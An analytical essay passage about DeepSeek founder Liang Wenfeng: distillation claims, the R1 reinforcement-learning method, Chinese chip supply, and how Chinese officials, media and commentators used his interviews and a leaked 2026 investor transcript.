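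Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side gave a way to check its claim, and both have an interest in the answer.

Distillation can save work because the stronger model's answers replace examples that people would otherwise have to write. Liang said that DeepSeek was short of such data, which gives the company a motive but doesn't prove that it used distillation. If it did, some of the factor of four in the calculation above should be credited to the American companies that paid for the original training. But DeepSeek could not have got MLA this way, because a closed model's answers don't reveal how its attention works or how much memory it uses.

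The best evidence that DeepSeek can also train a model without using a stronger one is the method it published with R1 in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described it again in the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started with V3's base model, which had learned to predict text but hadn't been trained to answer questions. They gave it problems in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, without any worked solutions.

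For each problem the model wrote a group of 16 answers. A correct answer earned a reward $r$ of 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving aside a reward for keeping to the required format. The training then compared each answer with its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with positive scores and less likely to write those with negative scores. When all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. Comparing answers within a group also saves compute, because the usual method needs a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be.

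This first version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and it began to check and revise its own work. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to make R1.

OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, four months before R1, so DeepSeek was following OpenAI in its choice of goal. But OpenAI had not published its method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek had to find its own method, which it then published. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper* (Gibney, 2025), a news report for *Nature*, cites the computer scientist Huan Sun's view that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models that year might have been inspired by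 R1 in some way. If originality is judged by whether others take up the work, R1's method counts as original.

In the *Nature* version, Guo and colleagues also wrote that V3's base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. They said some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model could have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly, but they had not included such material on purpose. Gibney reports that one of the paper's referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's outputs. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method showed it was probably good enough without them.

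This is a good answer to the claim that R1 was merely a copy, but it doesn't address the accusation of September 2026, because it concerns models from 2024 and January 2025, and DeepSeek has trained several since. A company can also invent a training method one year and take a competitor's outputs the next.

### A low-cost supplier to the world

Asked about the global division of labour, Liang said China would probably be the largest producer. In the extracts that Li and Wen published, he expects China to have the most electricity and the greatest capacity, including in chips, and to make AI more cheaply than anyone else, as it does with many other goods. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* calls this role a "token factory" for the world. ChinaTalk also notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour conversation.

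His reasoning was partly about competition. A company that hopes to keep 5% of the world's income will lose to one that accepts 1%, which will lose to one that accepts even less, until a company can no longer cover its costs. DeepSeek set its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. Liang called this a reasonable profit and thought most competitors couldn't match it.

Liang's forecast is less of a retreat than it first appears from his hope in 2024 that China would do more than make things cheaply and in great quantity, as people already expected. DeepSeek is a cheap supplier, but it is still a contributor, because its low prices come largely from original work on architecture that it gives away. Liang told the investors that if a competitor couldn't reproduce a DeepSeek model, he would explain how. His forecast doesn't rule out Chinese companies mostly competing to run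 the same few designs at the lowest price, however, and "contributor" would describe them less well.

The forecast also depends on chips that China can't yet make in sufficient numbers. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its 950-series chips, which Liang estimated were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer ones. That was too few to train the next generation of models. He put Huawei two years behind Nvidia and expected limited chip production to hold China back for about three more years, but not five. Most of the machines DeepSeek was buying still used Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that larger rivals needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

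Liang was buying from Huawei mainly to help it develop its software. Developers had avoided Chinese chips because they were hard to program, and Liang described their reluctance as a matter of confidence, which he had also found lacking among AI companies two years earlier. He hoped to show within a year that the chips work well. Buying from Huawei fits the earlier argument better than the rest of the 2026 plan does, because DeepSeek could now give Huawei first-hand some of the information that Chinese chip makers had been getting second-hand.

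## How did Chinese officials, media and commentators use his words?

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang spoke at a closed symposium in Beijing that Premier Li Qiang held to hear opinions on a draft of the government's annual work report. Within a week, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's charts of free apps in China and the United States. Reporters wanted to know what its founder thought, but he did not speak to them, so they went back to his two interviews with Waves.

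### Meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

The official account of the symposium, as translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, lists Liang among nine speakers but doesn't report what he said. The others included two bankers, two robotics experts, a champion gymnast and the Communist Party secretary of Zhejiang University, where Liang studied.

In a profile published by Pakistan's Business Recorder as *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*, Reuters took Liang's invitation to the symposium as Beijing's recognition that DeepSeek might upend the global AI order. The symposium took place on the day DeepSeek released R1, so any such recognition came before the model's success. Officials had probably chosen him for earlier work such as V3.

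The invitation is weak evidence that officials agreed with Liang's argument. According to Reuters, Baidu's Robin Li had spoken at a similar symposium a year earlier, and he had said in 2023 that Chinese companies should concentrate on applying existing models. Yan Junjie of MiniMax spoke at the January 2026 symposium, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI* reports that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, attended a later symposium, where the premier called for faster adoption of AI in industry. The premier seems to invite whoever is prominent at the time, and he himself emphasizes applications.

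On 17 February 2025, Liang attended a meeting between President Xi Jinping and private entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) lists six executives who spoke, including the founders of Huawei and the robot maker Unitree, but Liang is not on the list. The main state outlets named only some of the guests. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*, a social media account of the state broadcaster's parent group confirmed that he was there. The official account's headline, given in Sinocism's *Xi Jinping emphasized at the private enterprise symposium* (2025), is about the bright prospects of private business. Liang's attendance was a sign of political favour, but it had little to do with his view of why China lagged.

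### What the profiles quoted

CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm, published a profile of Liang on 27 January. In it, Zhao (2025), in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek*, printed passages from both interviews in Chinese and English. The selection differs from the one in the Reuters profile:

| Liang's remark | CGTN | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| The real gap is between originality and imitation | Yes | Yes |
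| Nvidia's lead is the work of the whole Western technical community | Yes | No |
| Innovation needs as little management as possible | Yes | No |
| For thirty years, Chinese technology companies cared only about making money | No | Yes |
| China lacks confidence, not capital | No | In paraphrase |
| China should contribute instead of free riding | No | No |
| Bans on advanced chips are DeepSeek's problem | No | No |

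Zhao's profile keeps Liang's credit to the West and his praise of light management, both of which a state broadcaster might have been expected to cut. It also includes his remark that Chinese society has too little "hardcore innovation" for top talent to stand out. It omits his criticism of Chinese business and his idea that China had been living off other people's work. Zhao had limited space, so the omissions may not have been political. But a reader of the profile would learn that Liang wanted China to stop following and miss his view that it owed something to the rest of the world.

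Zhao's summary also differs slightly from what Liang said. Liang argued that Chinese AI needs a technical community like the one behind Nvidia. Zhao summarized this as a need for China to "build its own technological ecosystem", which sounds more like a plan for independence.

The Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025) did mention free riding, in a profile published a week after Xi's meeting. It also made Liang sound more strident by putting an exclamation mark after his line that Chinese AI can't follow forever and describing him as calling out the words. In the interview, he was calmly explaining DeepSeek's choices to Yu. The writer was less impressed by R1 than many others were. In the writer's view, R1 proved only that Liang could make a model about as good as OpenAI's latest, and his real moment would come when DeepSeek released a next-generation model first. This fairly applies Liang's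 own standard, under which narrowing the gap still counts as following.

According to the same profile, journalists asked DeepSeek's chatbot to write a question for Liang. It asked whether the company's low costs came from cheap chips stockpiled by his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which would make them "arbitrage" of financial resources and not a technical advance. The Xinmin Weekly writer thought this summed up most of the controversy about DeepSeek. The suspicion is partly justified, since few start-ups could have paid for such research, but MLA saves memory regardless of how a company got its chips.

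Some of DeepSeek's admirers in other outlets took its efficiency as proof that the chip shortage no longer mattered much, a conclusion Liang had not drawn. *锚定AI普惠“新坐标* (2025), published by Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times, credits DeepSeek with breaking the industry's habit of "piling up compute". Yao Xu (2025), a Fudan University scholar, similarly told the overseas edition of People's Daily in *How China Propels Global AI Innovation* that local talent and open source had let DeepSeek get high performance from limited computing power and so break the logic of a "computing power monopoly". Liang had said in 2024 that bans on chips were his company's main problem, and DeepSeek's efficiency was a way of coping with the shortage.

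### Self-reliance and contribution

China's leaders have a goal that sounds close to Liang's, technological self-reliance (科技自立自强). Gao Wen, director of the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, wrote about it in People's Daily in February 2025, in an article Sinocism translated as *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. In the Chinese text on Laoyaoba, Gao describes developing AI as an important step towards self-reliance and argues that whoever gets ahead in AI will have more say in the world.

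Two months later, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. Its official title combined self-reliance with an "application orientation", and Liang had criticised roughly that orientation in Chinese companies. That May, the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made the report of the session required reading for staff and students and listed Gao's article as optional.

A country is self-reliant if it can manage without foreign suppliers, whereas it contributes by making things that others use. A Chinese factory that made a perfect copy of an Nvidia chip would make China much more self-reliant without adding anything original. MLA is a new design that anyone can use, but DeepSeek developed it on American chips. The two goals often coincide, because a design that needs less hardware is especially useful to a country that can't buy enough of it. They conflict when a Chinese company has something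 valuable that foreign rivals could use. Liang would publish it, while an official concerned with self-reliance might have reason to keep it in China.

China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, has emphasized DeepSeek's openness to the world. One opinion piece quotes Liang's remark that he hires for passion and curiosity, and compares the company's openness to China's visa-free policies. The editorial *Openness, cooperation serve AI development* (2026) uses DeepSeek's V4 model to argue for international collaboration. China Daily has also admitted that some "bottleneck" problems remain, but it cites V4 and Chinese robotics as signs that China has "both the ability and the confidence" to go on. Liang had said that confidence was what Chinese companies lacked.

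An article on one of China Daily's (2025) sites goes further and presents Chinese AI as neither a copy of the West's closed models nor fully dependent on foreign open-source technology. The article treats originality as an existing national trait based on one company, whereas Liang thought most Chinese companies had yet to attempt it.

The wish to contribute can itself be patriotic. Afra Wang's ChinaTalk essay *DeepSeek and Destiny* quotes the technology writer Kevin Xu, who thinks Chinese open-source engineers know that Chinese companies have taken a lot of free foreign software and that many Westerners assume everything Chinese is stolen. He thinks "some nationalism, some engineering pride" makes them want to build something good enough for foreign companies to take in turn. That would explain how the same sentence from Liang could appeal both to people who wanted China to join a global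 community and to people who wanted it to win.

### "National destiny" and a forged reply

Feng Ji, the producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, supplied the slogan for the patriotic response. Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs* quotes his post on the social network Weibo, which said DeepSeek "may be a technology achievement that can change a nation's fortune". He was delighted that it came from "a pure Chinese company". Others soon left out the word "may". In Afra Wang's account, Feng declares DeepSeek an achievement on the level of national destiny (国运), and headlines then asked whether it could really change the country's fate.

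The word has a long history in Chinese thought about the rise and fall of dynasties, and Xi used it in 2018 when he told scientists that reform concerned the nation's destiny. It suited the mood of the 2025 New Year holiday, when feng shui masters went to inspect Liang's family home in Guangdong. In December 2025, the organisers of an annual survey of the Chinese language chose DeepSeek as the domestic word of the year. People were still talking about destiny in 2026, when Xinmin Weekly quoted people in the industry who thought DeepSeek's effect on the nation's destiny was still underrated.

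On New Year's Eve, a reply to this talk circulated under Liang's name. It described DeepSeek as standing on the shoulders of giants and adding "a few more screws" to China's language models. According to Afra Wang, the reply was a fake that many people believed and shared. She doesn't say who wrote it or how it was exposed, but she suggests that people liked it because it showed the modesty they hoped for in a Chinese engineer. The reply did sound somewhat like Liang, who had called V2 an ordinary innovation by American standards. But he had also said that the gap was one of originality, and the line about screws leaves out that challenge.

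The Korea Times' *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over* (2025) quotes a prominent adviser to Beijing who thought DeepSeek had "naturally spawned a wave of strong nationalist sentiment". He called DeepSeek a milestone but warned that China was still far behind the United States.

### Commentators on China's own technology sector

Wanning Sun, a media scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, read Liang's interviews as a challenge to his peers in China (Sun, 2025). Foreign commentators were discussing what DeepSeek meant for America, and she thought the coverage had missed his main target. In her view, he was telling the leaders of Chinese AI to throw away their playbooks or make way for younger people, and he didn't sound like someone who wanted to be the face of a national project. She misdates the 2024 interview to 2023, but her reading fits the text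 better than the patriotic one does, because most of his examples of what had gone wrong were Chinese investors and companies that had chosen not to try.

*DeepSeek poses a challenge to Beijing as much as to Silicon Valley*, an article in The Economist, extended the criticism to the government, because DeepSeek had succeeded without state direction. Liang's remarks on management partly support this, but he was describing how to run a company and didn't attack industrial policy.

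The columnist Changhua Chen (2025), in *What Insights Does DeepSeek Offer for China's Economy?*, predicted that DeepSeek's breakthrough might encourage more companies to do basic research instead of always following others. This is close to Liang's own hope that a few successful examples would change people's minds.

Song-Chun Zhu, the Peking University scientist who wants China to explore alternatives to large language models, made his case on 11 January 2025, nine days before R1 came out. Like Liang, he complained of imitation and a lack of confidence, but in the interview with Yuan he blamed a "U.S.-dominated narrative" in which data, compute and chips are barriers that no other country can overcome. He said this narrative discourages companies elsewhere from investing and draws capital to the United States, where it funds more research and widens the real gap. Zhu argued that China should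 rely on its own technology and ideas and tell its own story about AI.

Zhu's mechanism is plausible for investment, and it resembles Liang's account of how Chinese investors reacted to ChatGPT. But Liang never suggested that the chip barrier was only a story. Unlike Liang, Zhu explicitly tied originality to self-reliance. He wanted China to stop depending on foreign ideas, while Liang wanted to add to what Western-led communities had built.

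Huang Ping, a public policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, thought China should worry less about originality. In a September 2025 essay, published in English by Sinification as *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he agreed that China is weak at going from 0 to 1. He traced the weakness to a tradition that values useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake. Since he didn't expect this to change soon, he wanted the government to spend less on basic research and use its own departments and companies as customers for AI applications. His team had interviewed people at research institutes and companies in two of China's richest regions over two years, and most of them rated Chinese industry as only middling in technology.

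Huang disagrees with Liang mainly about the cause. A habit left over from one period of growth can change within a generation, but a tradition many centuries old probably can't. DeepSeek is an awkward case for Huang because he credits V2 with "architectural innovation" and dates the current stage of the competition from it. Still, a single company can't refute a claim about a whole country. Huang could also welcome DeepSeek's research without changing his mind about public money, since a hedge fund paid for it.

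### The leaked transcript

When the transcript of Liang's May 2026 meeting with investors spread online that July, many readers were most taken with one word, restraint (克制). In *Low profile, high AI ambition*, Feng (2026) wrote that Liang's talk of low margins and open models appealed to a culture that values humility and patience. In *梁文锋的8个“不”和1个“要”*, the 数字力场 columnist She Zongming (2026) counted five uses of the word. He admired Liang for the things DeepSeek refuses to do for the sake of AGI, such as maximise profit, close its models or build a super-app. He even saw restraint in Liang's hedge fund, because Liang had spent a billion yuan on chips when he could have put the money back into trading.

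She Zongming also questioned whether DeepSeek, which has no performance targets and little overtime, could keep working this way with thousands of employees and a stock market listing. He asked what would happen if continual learning did not lead to AGI, since DeepSeek had given up other routes to concentrate on it.

The journalist Yao Yun (2026), writing for a Chinese business outlet in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, observes that readers had learned from Liang's few public remarks to expect a very modest speaker with enormous goals. The PDF matched that expectation, so people accepted it before anyone had produced a recording. Yao warns that the better a document fits an existing image, the less readers question it. The forged New Year reply had fooled people in the same way, though investors later vouched for the PDF.

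Yao also found passages that didn't fit the image. In 2024 Liang described a company without hierarchy, but in the transcript he concedes that some departments now need a fairly strict one. He speaks of goodwill towards the world and also says that DeepSeek is a company and has to survive. Yao thinks these tensions make Liang more believable as a founder who has to make choices. But he adds that if results got worse, the public could easily turn the same words against Liang, taking "restraint" to mean that DeepSeek can't make money and freedom from targets to be bad management.

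Neither commentator mentions that Liang had changed his explanation of the gap with the United States and now attributed it to compute. Yao compares the transcript with the 2024 interview in some detail, covering tone, pricing and management, and recalls Liang's wish for China to contribute original technology. On compute, she only praises DeepSeek's efficiency with scarce chips.

Zhang had put Liang's claim about compute in a headline, and the state-owned outlet Yicai reported his remarks on China's lag and its reliance on Nvidia. The change in his position was easy to miss, because he had been complaining about chips since 2024 and because commentators checking whether the speaker was really Liang had reason to look for what had stayed the same. His claim that compute explained nearly everything was still awkward for some of his admirers. Some outlets had praised DeepSeek for ending the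 reliance on compute, and Zhu could have counted the remark as an example of the American story he wanted China to reject.

Liang was reportedly unhappy about the attention. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported for Bloomberg on 25 July that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round, in which it hoped to raise at least 10 billion yuan. Their unnamed sources attributed the decision partly to his frustration over the online reports, but didn't specify which remarks had bothered him. DeepSeek told some investors in person or by phone that they wouldn't be signing in the coming days, but left open the possibility of resuming later. By then the government's ties to the company went beyond a symposium invitation, because a state AI investment fund had bought into the first round.
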